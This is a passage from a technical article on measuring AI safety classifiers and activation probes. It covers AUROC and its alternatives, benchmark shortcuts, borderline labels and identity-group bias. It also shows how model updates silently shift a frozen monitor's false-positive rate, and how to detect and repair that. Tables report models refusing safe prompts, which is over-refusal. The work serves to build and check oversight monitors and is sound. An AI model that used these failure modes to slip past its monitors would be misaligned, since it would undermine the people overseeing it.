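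average of L(c) = 4 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUROC).

The weights are the trouble. They follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores. If the scores are calibrated, c itself is the best threshold, so each value of c gets a weight equal to the share of items with that score. (When the ROC curve has dents, the result applies to its convex hull.)

For example, after isotonic regression, three of the ten prompts from earlier sections score 0, two score 1/2, three score 2/3 and two score 1, and the AUROC is 0.90. So 20% of the weight falls on equal costs, and 30% on false alarms being twice as bad as misses. The other half falls on the two extremes, where one kind of error has zero cost. L(c) is 0.2 at the two middle values and 0 at the extremes, so its weighted average is 0.1, which matches the formula.

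Now suppose the classifier reports only whether each prompt scored above 0.5. Its calibrated scores are 0.8 for the five flagged prompts and 0.2 for the others, and its AUROC is 0.80. Half of the AUROC's weight now falls on the case where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and half on the case where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Comparing AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 therefore weighs the two kinds of error differently for each classifier, even though missing a request for bomb-making instructions is equally bad whichever classifier misses it.

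Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies one set of weights to every classifier. By default the weights follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, proportional to c × (1 − c), which is highest at equal costs and falls to zero at either extreme. The H-measure rescales the average loss so that a useless classifier gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Hand advises researchers who have their own view of the costs to use their own weights, and to report the default as well so that others can compare results. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand, 2012) proposes a different default with heavily unbalanced data in mind.

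The H-measure's ranking of two classifiers can change with the base rate, so using it does not guarantee the better choice for an operator who needs a low FPR. With the original default and a base rate of 1%, the H-measure is 0.14 for classifier A and 0.004 for B, so A, which does better at 1% FPR, ranks higher. On a balanced test set it is 0.43 for A and 0.54 for B, the same order as AUROC. The base rate is an input to the formula, so a researcher can use the rate expected in real traffic without collecting new data.

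Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from one of Hand's assumptions. They note that AUROC treats all classifiers alike as a measure of ranking. It implies classifier-dependent costs only if one assumes that operators always use the best threshold for their costs. They consider this assumption too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data.

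Their own interpretation draws c at random, with all values equally likely, and separately sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item. The expected loss is then

2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2.

This expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier, so the objection that AUROC is incoherent fails. But this reading assumes that the operator sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item, regardless of costs, which is quite unlike what the operator of a safety classifier does. On balanced data, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because the random threshold is so often a bad one. With a base rate of 1%, the randomly chosen item is nearly always benign, and the resulting FPR would exceed 1% at least 98% of the time.

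Flach and colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve for operators who do find the best threshold. This measure averages the lowest achievable loss, with equal weight on every value of a single number that combines the base rate with the relative costs. Lower is better, and A scores 0.147 while B scores 0.126, so B is also better by this measure. An operator who already has a limit on false alarms doesn't need to average over every possible cost and can compare classifiers at or below that limit.

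### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR limit. With a limit of 1%, it is 0.003 for A and 0.0005 for B. Dividing by the limit gives more readable numbers, 0.30 and 0.05, which are the average TPRs over FPRs from 0 to 1%. Each is also the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one drawn from the 1% of benign items with the highest scores.

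Software may scale the area differently. When given a false-positive-rate limit, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* rescales the area so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. On that scale, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.52, so a reader needs to know both the limit and the scale.

The limit should be the highest FPR that the operator would accept. A higher limit has the same problem as the full AUROC. Partial AUC can also be misleading when the operating point is at the limit itself. For example, it favours A for any limit up to about 34%, although B catches more harmful items at every FPR above 14%. An operator who has settled on an FPR of 20% should therefore compare the TPRs at 20%, not the areas up to it.

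### Why TPR at 1% FPR is noisy

The TPR at 1% FPR directly measures what the operator needs to know, but estimating it takes far more benign items than estimating AUROC. With 250 benign test items, an FPR of at most 1% allows two false positives. The threshold must therefore fall between the second and third highest benign scores, so two or three items determine it.

Another sample of 250 benign items would have different highest scores. If the threshold sits just above the third highest benign score, the true FPR has a 95% chance of being between about 0.25% and 2.9%. On A's curve, those FPRs correspond to TPRs of 15% and 61%. With 10,000 benign items, the range for the true FPR narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

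In the probe study, the bootstrap interval for one version of Qwen2.5 was much wider for TPR at 1% FPR than for AUROC. The optimised probe had an AUROC of 0.981 (95% interval 0.975 to 0.986) and a TPR at 1% FPR of 71.8% (45.5% to 84.0%). The test had 750 benign prompts, so seven or eight of them determined the threshold. Averaging over 12 models makes the overall gain of nine points more credible than any single model's result, but all 12 share the same test prompts, so the average still depends on a small number of difficult benign ones.

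With a small test set, the TPR at 1% FPR also depends on how it is defined. With 250 benign items, the FPR can be 0.8% or 1.2% but not 1%. Chegini and colleagues require an FPR of at most 1%, which here would mean using 0.8%. Llorente-Saguer instead draws a straight line between the neighbouring points on the ROC curve and takes the TPR at exactly 1%. Where the curve is steep, the two methods can give TPRs that differ by several percentage points.

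A paired bootstrap can compare two classifiers, with both thresholds reset in every resample. Keeping the original thresholds would leave out the largest source of error. Collecting more benign items helps most, and they are usually easier to get than harmful ones. Unlike with AUROC, they help even when harmful items are scarce, because they make the threshold more precise. At an FPR of 0.1%, a test set needs at least 1,000 benign items to allow a single false positive, and about 100,000 to match the precision that 10,000 give at 1%. Even then, the estimate holds only for the model and traffic that produced the scores, since the FPR at a fixed threshold can move away from its target when either changes.

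## How test sets, labels and groups change the AUC

An AUROC depends on the test set as well as the classifier, because it averages over both the benign and the harmful items. In the ten-prompt example, with the classifier unchanged, removing the benign prompt scored 0.80 raises the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.95. Keeping that prompt and adding ten benign prompts that score below 0.30, such as requests for recipes, also raises it to 0.95.

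### Easy and hard benign items

Suppose a share w of the benign items is hard, meaning that they sound harmful, and the rest are easy. The overall AUROC is then a weighted average,

AUROC = (1 − w) × A_easy + w × A_hard,

where A_easy and A_hard are the AUROCs with only the easy or only the hard benign items. XSTest's benign prompts are hard ones, and probably the reason that ShieldGemma did badly at a 1% FPR in Llorente-Saguer's test.

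The mix of easy and hard benign prompts can also determine which of two guards has the higher overall AUROC. Suppose guard C has an AUROC of 0.995 with easy benign prompts and 0.75 with hard ones, while guard D has 0.97 and 0.85. If a tenth of the benign prompts are hard, C scores 0.971 overall and D scores 0.958. Their scores are equal if a fifth are hard, and if half are hard, C scores 0.873 and D scores 0.910. If a developer reports the two AUROCs separately, each operator can weight them by the mix in their own traffic.

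Some benchmarks have no benign items. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested 17 vision-language models on VLSU, their own benchmark of image-text pairs, and on three older benchmarks. GLM-4.1V, an open-weight reasoning model, had an F1 of 99.8% on one of the older benchmarks and 51.9% on VLSU. But the accuracies and F1 scores on the older benchmarks fit test sets with only harmful items, where flagging everything would give an F1 of 100%. On VLSU, where a third of the items count as harmful, it would give 49%. Much of the drop could therefore come from VLSU having benign items that a model can wrongly flag, so the drop doesn't show that VLSU's harmful items are harder to recognise.

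### Pooling items from different sources

Test sets often combine several sources, and a classifier can get a high AUROC by recognising the source. Suppose source A has 90 benign and 10 harmful items, and the classifier gives them all a score of 0.1. Source B has 10 benign and 90 harmful items, all scored 0.9. Within each source, every pair of one harmful and one benign item is tied, so both AUROCs are 0.5. The pooled set has 10,000 such pairs, and its AUROC is 0.9.

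| Harmful item from | Benign item from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | tied |
| A | B | 100 | wrong order |
| B | A | 8,100 | right order |
| B | B | 900 | tied |

Counting ties as half gives 9,000 out of 10,000 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.90. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the items at 0.1 and 90% of those at 0.9 are harmful. Yet an operator whose traffic all resembles source A would get the same score for every item, which neither the pooled AUROC nor the pooled ECE would show.

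Pooling sources can also make the AUROC lower than it is within each source. Suppose source C has 90 harmful items scored 0.3 and 10 benign ones scored 0.2, while source D has 10 harmful items scored 0.8 and 90 benign ones scored 0.7. The classifier ranks perfectly within each source, but the pooled AUROC is 0.19 because the 90 harmful items from C score below the 90 benign items from D. An operator who set a separate threshold for each source would make no errors.

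A milder version of this occurs in VSCBench, where each query comes with three safe and three unsafe images. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, an audit of six multimodal safety benchmarks, tested 14 open-weight models with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters. The team subtracted from each score the average score for the same query's six images. This raised the models' average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.834. Much of the misordering therefore came from queries that raised or lowered all their images' scores together. When the images were first shuffled between queries, the same correction gave only 0.765. The correction needs no labels, but it needs both safe and unsafe images for each query, which an operator may not have.

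Adding a source whose items all have the same label can also change the AUROC. MOSSBench, a test of oversensitivity, has 300 benign and 244 harmful items, and the audit's merged set adds 167 harmful items from the SIUO benchmark. Qwen3.5-2B's AUROC was 0.723 on MOSSBench alone and 0.605 on the merged set. The drop implies an AUROC of about 0.43 for the SIUO items against the benign ones, slightly worse than chance.

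### Labels that the image file gives away

A classifier can also exploit accidental differences between harmful and benign items. MSSBench chat has 600 pairs of photographs, and each pair shares a request that is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The safe photographs came from COCO, a standard image collection, and the unsafe ones from the web. The audit found that labelling every image longer than 640 pixels as unsafe was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models given the same task, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, at 88.4%.

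The table shows how well models rank the items in each benchmark using two kinds of partial information. The file classifier uses only properties such as image size, file size and JPEG quality. For the request-only figures, the 14 open-weight models received the request without the image.

| Benchmark | AUROC, file classifier | AUROC, request only, best model | AUROC, request only, median model |
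|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 0.879 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MSSBench embodied (simulated scenes) | 0.484 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| ASIMOV (robot safety) | 0.477 | 0.758 | 0.650 |
| MOSSBench with SIUO | 0.601 | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| HoliSafe | 0.578 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| VSCBench | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |

(The request-only AUROC is 0.5 by design where the safe and unsafe scenes share a request. For VSCBench the audit gives the file classifier's accuracy, 53.2%, instead of an AUROC.)

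A request that names the danger is legitimate evidence of harm, unlike file size. But if models can rank items well from the request alone, a high AUROC doesn't show that they interpreted the image correctly. On HoliSafe, seven of the 14 models ranked the items better without the image. Molmo2-O-7B had the highest AUROC from the request alone, but its AUROC fell to 0.874 when it was also given the image. In 150 pairs from MSSBench embodied, both items have the same request, so only the image can distinguish them. The models' average AUROC was 0.548 on those pairs, compared with 0.639 on the full set.

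A benchmark can contain a shortcut that a model doesn't use. The team padded every MSSBench chat image to the same square size and rescored four of the models. The AUROCs of the two best rankers fell by only 0.013 and 0.006, so they had hardly relied on image size. A classifier trained on data collected in the same way would have more opportunity to learn the shortcut.

The team tried to remove the file cues by selecting 88 pairs in which the images are similar in size and the file classifier doesn't confidently rank them correctly. The size rule is right on exactly half of these pairs. A file classifier refitted to them still had an AUROC of 0.597, so a weak cue may remain.

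The 14 models' AUROC rankings on the corrected pairs and on the full set had a correlation of 0.71. Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 13th to 5th, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 4th to 9th, and Janus-Pro-1B fell from 9th to 13th. Some of these changes are noise. With 88 harmful and 88 benign cases, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, and Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC fell by only 0.04. Qwen3.5-0.8B's rise from 0.658 to 0.826 is harder to attribute to chance. Padding the images had already raised its AUROC on the full set to 0.754, which suggests that differences in image size had been distorting its scores.

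### AUPRC and the base rate

Changing only the proportion of harmful items changes AUPRC but not the expected AUROC. If each of the five benign prompts in the ten-prompt example appeared ten times, the base rate would fall from 50% to 9%. The AUROC would still be 0.84, but average precision would fall from 0.85 to 0.54.

Adjusting for the chance level doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which adjustment is used. Dividing average precision by the base rate gives 1.7 before the change and 6.0 after it, which suggests the classifier improved. Another common adjustment, the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain, falls from 0.71 to 0.50, which suggests it got worse. Neither adjustment makes an AUPRC of 0.90 on a balanced benchmark comparable to one of 0.60 on a set with 5% harmful items.

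They can be compared after recalculating precision at a common base rate π. At each threshold,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

and the area under the new curve is the AUPRC that the classifier would have at that base rate. This removes the effect of the mix of labels, but one test set may still have harder items than the other.

Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC is a better measure than AUC when harmful items are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead readers in that case, because people misinterpret specificity (one minus the FPR). A specificity of 99% sounds nearly perfect even when most flags are false alarms. A precision-recall plot shows what share of flags are correct.

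In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC for comparing models when classes are imbalanced. They analyse how each measure responds to a model's mistakes and warn that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for subpopulations with more frequent positive labels.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a benign item is in position k of the ranking and a harmful one is just below it, with t other harmful items above them both. Swapping the two corrects one pair, which raises AUROC by 1/(h × b) wherever in the ranking it happens. Average precision rises by

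(t + 1) / (h × k × (k + 1)),

which is usually much larger near the top, where k is small.

Suppose a test set has ten messages from two communities. The top four in the ranking come from a hostile forum, in the order harmful, benign, harmful, harmful. The other six come from a help desk, and only the fourth of them is harmful. One developer corrects a mistake in the forum's ranking by swapping positions 2 and 3, and another corrects one in the help desk's by swapping positions 7 and 8. Each fix raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79. But the forum fix raises average precision by 0.083 and the help-desk fix by only 0.018, because the forum's messages are higher in the ranking.

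The two papers make different claims, and both can be right. Saito and Rehmsmeier are concerned with how people read plots, and a low base rate is a good reason to report precision. It is a weaker reason to choose a model by AUPRC, because TPR at the chosen FPR also emphasises the top of the ranking, and the amount of emphasis doesn't depend on the base rate. Reporting that TPR for each community would also show which communities an improvement helped.

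### Borderline content

AUROC requires every item to be labelled harmful or benign, but many items are neither. Of VLSU's 8,187 image-text pairs, human annotators labelled 2,186 safe, 3,312 borderline and 2,689 unsafe. Palaskar and colleagues define borderline content as content that touches on a harmful subject without malicious intent, often for education or discussion. They think a model should answer it helpfully but with caution. For their comparison with older benchmarks, which needed two labels, they counted borderline content as safe.

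The choice can change the AUROC a lot. Suppose a classifier separates unsafe from safe items with an AUROC of 0.95, unsafe from borderline items with 0.75, and borderline from safe items with 0.80. The table shows the resulting AUROCs with VLSU's mix of labels.

| Treatment of borderline items | AUROC | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.95 | 55% |
| Counted as benign | 0.83 | 33% |
| Counted as harmful | 0.87 | 73% |

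The scores are the same in every row. AUPRC would shift even more, because the base rate changes too.

The labels given to borderline items can make a classifier miscalibrated even when they don't change its AUROC. Suppose an ideal three-level classifier scores every safe item 0, every borderline item 0.5 and every unsafe item 1. Its AUROC is 1 whether the borderline items are labeled benign or harmful. But calibration requires half of the items scored 0.5 to be harmful, and here either none or all of them are. If 40% of the items are borderline, the ECE is 0.20 either way. Recalibrating would move the 0.5 to 0 or 1, which would match the labels but lose the information that these items were borderline.

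How strict a model looks also depends on how borderline items are treated. Palaskar and colleagues measured how often Gemini 1.5 refused to answer under two instructions, one stressing harmlessness and the other helpfulness.

| Refusal rate | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless instruction | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful instruction | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
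| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmless instruction | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpful instruction | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

If a refusal counts as a flag, Gemini's FPR with the harmless instruction is 35% on safe items alone. It rises to 51% if borderline items also count as benign and are mixed with safe items in VLSU's proportions. The helpful instruction lowers Gemini's refusals at every level, as a higher threshold would. With the same instruction, Qwen refused more safe items and fewer unsafe ones, which moving a threshold can't do.

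In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep borderline cases separate by labelling requests and responses on five ordered levels. They ran three guard models. One has three possible verdicts and the others have two each, which makes 12 combinations. They grouped these into "safe core", "safe leaning disputed", "boundary uncertain", "unsafe leaning disputed" and "unsafe core", and used labelled data to check that the share of unsafe items rises from each level to the next. Only unanimous verdicts count as core.

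These levels measure disagreement between guards, which is not quite the same as severity. A dangerous request in obscure language could get a middle level because one guard failed to detect the danger. When people labelled 600 items, their most common choice matched the original level for 52.5% of the items and was within one level for 83.8%.

The guard trained on these labels estimates the probability that an item is above each of levels 1 to 4. It uses these probabilities to calculate the expected level μ, between 1 and 5, and a risk score of 100 × (μ − 1) / 4. The score isn't a probability of harm. An item that is certainly at level 3 scores 50, and so does an item with an even chance of being at level 1 or level 5. The operator might let the first through with a warning and send the second to a reviewer.

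Small differences in the score mean little. For pairs of items less than 5 points apart, people agreed with the score's order for 34% of pairs, chose the opposite order for 28%, and called the rest equal. For pairs at least 50 points apart, they agreed with the score's order 97% of the time. AUROC counts a pair with close scores as much as a pair with widely separated scores, provided the two items have different labels.

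Wang and colleagues counted "boundary uncertain" items as unsafe when they calculated F1 on their own benchmark, while Palaskar and colleagues made the opposite choice for borderline content. Neither choice is wrong, because the middle categories are defined differently, but the different choices make the two benchmarks' figures hard to compare. With ordered labels, a developer could instead report an AUROC for each possible cutoff between safe and unsafe. Five levels would give four AUROCs, and an operator could use the one whose cutoff is closest to their own policy.

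### AUCs for identity groups

A good overall AUROC can hide a classifier that treats comments about one group of people as more harmful than they are. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three AUROCs to detect this in classifiers of toxic comments. Each compares a different pair of sets, where the "background" is every comment outside the group:

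- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and benign comments within the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful background comments with benign comments in the group. A low value points to false alarms for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares benign background comments with harmful comments in the group. A low value points to missed harm.

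Suppose a classifier adds a constant to the score of every comment that mentions a certain identity.

| Comments | Benign scores | Harmful scores |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 |
| Group, shifted by 0.35 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 |
| Group, shifted by 0.15 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

With the larger shift, the subgroup AUC is 1 because the order within the group hasn't changed. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is only 0.67, because the harmful background comments score higher than the group's benign ones in six of nine pairs. At a threshold of 0.45, the classifier makes no mistakes on background comments but flags two of the group's three benign ones. If the group supplied 5% of the harmful comments and 5% of the benign ones, the overall AUROC would still be 0.98.

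With the smaller shift, all three AUCs are 1, but a threshold of 0.30 would flag two of the group's three benign comments and no benign background comments. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label. For benign comments, it is the chance that one from the group scores higher than one from the background, minus a half. It is 0 if neither set tends to score higher, and 0.39 for the smaller shift. A gap doesn't always matter in practice, since a threshold of 0.45 would separate all the comments correctly.

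The team applied these measures to two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a moderation service, using 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the original version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43, so a benign sentence with that word was more likely than not to outscore a harmful sentence without it. A later version, trained with extra benign examples that mentioned such identities, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. But the equality gap for benign sentences with the word fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, so they still scored much too high compared with other benign sentences.

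On real comments, the improvement was mostly in short ones, where the team had added the most training examples. These data also suggest how the bias arises. People labelled 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. As in the pooling example, a classifier can raise its overall AUROC by scoring every comment that mentions homosexuality higher, including the benign ones. Group AUCs can detect this only if the labels are reliable, because labels from annotators who share the bias will agree with the inflated scores.

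An earlier measure of bias, pinned AUC, is a single AUROC computed on equal-sized samples from the group and from the whole test set. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, explains that the group with the lowest pinned AUC is taken to suffer the most bias. But Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, found that pinned AUC can overstate or understate bias when groups differ in their share of harmful comments.

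Suppose the classifier adds 0.35 to the group's scores, half of the background comments are harmful, and the group is a negligible part of the test set. The pinned AUC is 0.92 if half of the group's comments are harmful, 0.82 if 10% are, and 0.98 if 90% are. The BPSN AUC is 0.67 in all three cases.

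## When the threshold stays fixed and the model or data change

In the identity-group example, the classifier added a constant to one group's scores. An update to the model that a probe reads can similarly shift every item's score. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the FPR and TPR change even when the ranking stays the same.

### A shift in two normal distributions

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and harmful scores one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between a random harmful score and a random benign one then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive,

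AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) = 0.983,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At a threshold of 2.33, the classifier flags 1% of benign items and 75% of harmful ones.

An update adds 1 to every score. The AUROC stays at 0.983, because adding a constant to the scores keeps them in the same order. But the threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the FPR rises to 9.2%. Among 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, false alarms increase from about 100 to about 910, and precision falls from 43% to 9%.

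| Change, with the threshold kept at 2.33 | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Add 1 to every score | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Subtract 1 from every score | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Multiply every score by 1.5 | 0.983 | 6.0% | 93% |
| Subtract 1 from harmful scores only | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |

Subtracting 1 from every score cuts the TPR to 37%, and so does subtracting 1 from only the harmful scores. If every score fell, lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores the original operating point. If only the harmful scores fell, no threshold restores it, and the lower AUROC reflects that.

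The same upward shift in scores multiplies the FPR by a larger factor when the target FPR is stricter. Adding 1 to every score multiplies an FPR of 5% by about 5, an FPR of 1% by about 9, and an FPR of 0.1% by about 18. A shift of only 0.27 standard deviations doubles an FPR of 1%.

Changes in traffic can have the same effect without a model update. If users start sending benign prompts that score 1 higher on average, the FPR again rises to 9.2%, while the AUROC on the old test set remains 0.983. In a real example, Weng and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on UnsafeBench, and the same thresholds produced an FPR above 5% on HoliSafe.

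### Sixteen updates under a frozen probe

To measure the effect of changing the model, Shire and Kim trained probes on one version of a language model, set a threshold for a 1% FPR, and applied both unchanged to a later version. They did this for 16 public updates of open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, and tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. In each case they trained five probes and split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

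The FPR at least doubled in ten cases and fell to half or less in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B v0.1 changed from the base model to the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that case, and no other case had a larger change in either direction.

The table shows eight of the 18 cases. Group 1 contains the updates that Shire and Kim tested first, and group 2 contains those they chose later under a fixed rule.

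| Group | Update | FPR after ÷ before | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
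| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| 2 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.1 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| 2 | Mistral-7B instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

(The group 1 rows use prompts from Aegis, and the group 2 rows use prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The first row's ratio is not exactly 15.12 ÷ 1.01 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.)

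In all ten cases with a large rise in FPR, the TPR rose too, as it does when every score moves up. An operator who looked only at how many harmful prompts the probe caught might think that the update had improved it, even though it also flagged many more benign prompts. At one layer of the Mistral model, the probe flagged 5% of XSTest's benign prompts before the update and 48% after it.

The update from Mistral instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The probe raised fewer false alarms, but the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 26% to 64%, even though its AUROC fell by only 0.004. An update can therefore make a frozen probe much more permissive, but this is the only such case, so it is unclear how often that happens.

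The individual ratios are less certain than the overall pattern. In four of the ten cases, the ratio fell below 2 in at least one split. Shire and Kim also chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing their first scores. The Mistral rise doesn't depend on those cut-offs, because its ratio was above 10 in nearly every split.

### How the two groups of updates differ

The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine group 1 cases but in only two of the nine group 2 cases. The groups differ in several ways besides the type of update, so this doesn't establish that turning a base model into a chatbot moves a probe's scores more than later updates do.

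All the updates in group 1 start from a base model, and six of the seven end with an instruction-tuned one. Shire and Kim gave both versions the raw prompt and averaged the activations over all its tokens. Group 2 consists of new releases of instruction-tuned models and single steps of post-training. In this group, each instruction-tuned model received the prompt in its own chat format, and the probe averaged the activations over only the user's message. Instruction-tuned models normally receive prompts in their chat format, so the raw prompts in group 1 may account for part of the damage.

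The format causes problems within group 2 as well. In three of the group's updates, the text surrounding the user's message changed along with the model, including both cases where the FPR at least doubled. When the probe used the activations at the last position of the formatted prompt, the FPR doubled in neither of those cases and fell to half or less in one. The probe's layer was also selected again for this test, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the position.

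Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral base model, keeping the starting model and prompt format the same. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the probe's FPR differed from its 1% target by a typical factor of 1.6 across layers. After 25 steps on safety data, the factor was about 10. More training did not move the FPR further from the target. Each dataset had only one training run, but the result suggests that the content of an update matters as well as its size. Even training on safety data moved the activations almost at right angles to the direction the probe uses, but the small component along that direction was enough to change the FPR this much.

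### Checking the AUROC and checking the scores

A natural way to check a probe after an update is to remeasure its AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) marks a probe as degraded if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. None of the 18 probes met either criterion.

Shire and Kim applied the same criteria to every second layer of the models in group 1, which gave 156 combinations of case and layer. On an average split, the FPR had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them, while the AUROC check flagged two. Lowering the 0.05 cut-off wouldn't solve the problem, because the AUROC went up in several cases where the FPR more than doubled.

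The FPR at a fixed threshold T depends on where the benign scores lie relative to T, so a check has to look at those scores. Shire and Kim use their mean and standard deviation, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the scores are roughly normal, the FPR changes by a factor of about

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)].

Adding 1 to every score in the normal example gives a ratio of 0.092/0.0099, or 9.3. The check flags an update when the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It requires only the benign prompts that set the threshold, scored with both versions of the model.

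| Check after the update | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of benign prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the flagged benign prompts works about as well as the formula and doesn't assume a normal distribution. It still makes mistakes, because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach the threshold before the update. The general Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of benign scores before and after the update. It raises many needless alarms because scores can change without moving the FPR much.

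To find out how much of the damage comes from the mean and spread, Shire and Kim took each benign prompt's old score x and calculated a new one,

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀.

Shifting and rescaling the old scores gives them the new mean and spread but keeps the shape of their distribution. The predictions for group 2 were registered before its test prompts were scored. The calculated change in false positive rate (FPR) was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. Shifting the mean alone came that close in 73.0%.

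Those percentages are inflated because the FPR barely changed in 41 of the 63 combinations, where predicting no change would also have been within a factor of 1.5. In the other 22, the mean and spread together accounted for the change 77% of the time, and the mean alone 41%. So most large changes come from changes in both the mean and the spread of benign scores, and correcting for the mean alone would often fail. The calculation uses the updated model's scores, so it can explain a change only after it has happened.

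Comparing the two models' activations was no substitute either. The two Llama base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, yet the FPR more than tripled between them.

### Resetting the threshold

Rescoring the stored benign prompts through the updated model and reapplying the original threshold rule corrects the threshold. In the normal example, this moves it from 2.33 to 3.33. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in each of the nine group 1 cases, and the average FPR on other benign prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The probe's weights stayed the same, and the repair needed no new labels.

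Resetting the threshold fixes the FPR, but the TPR still depends on the updated model. On Aegis prompts, the Mistral update raised the TPR from 39.6% to 79.1% at the old threshold, but at the new threshold the TPR was only 35.1%. The apparent gain in detection came entirely from flagging more prompts, both safe and unsafe. In the other updates, the TPR after the reset was close to its earlier level or higher.

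The repair works only if the operator kept the prompts themselves, not only their scores, and can read the new model's activations. The stored prompts must also resemble the benign traffic the probe now scores. If users have started to send benign prompts that score higher, resetting the threshold on old prompts will leave the FPR above target.

The stored prompts also need to be benign. If 10 of 1,000 are mislabelled harmful prompts, the threshold in the normal example rises to about 2.67 and the TPR falls from 75% to 63%.

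Using unlabelled traffic instead avoids storing prompts but makes the threshold depend on the base rate. Shire and Kim kept the share of all traffic above the threshold constant, which worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When 5% of the later traffic was harmful, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and on Aegis the TPR fell to between 20% and 23%. The method could not distinguish the additional harmful prompts from a shift in the scores, so it raised the threshold.

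A successful average also doesn't guarantee that a single reset will be accurate. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of benign items,

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p),

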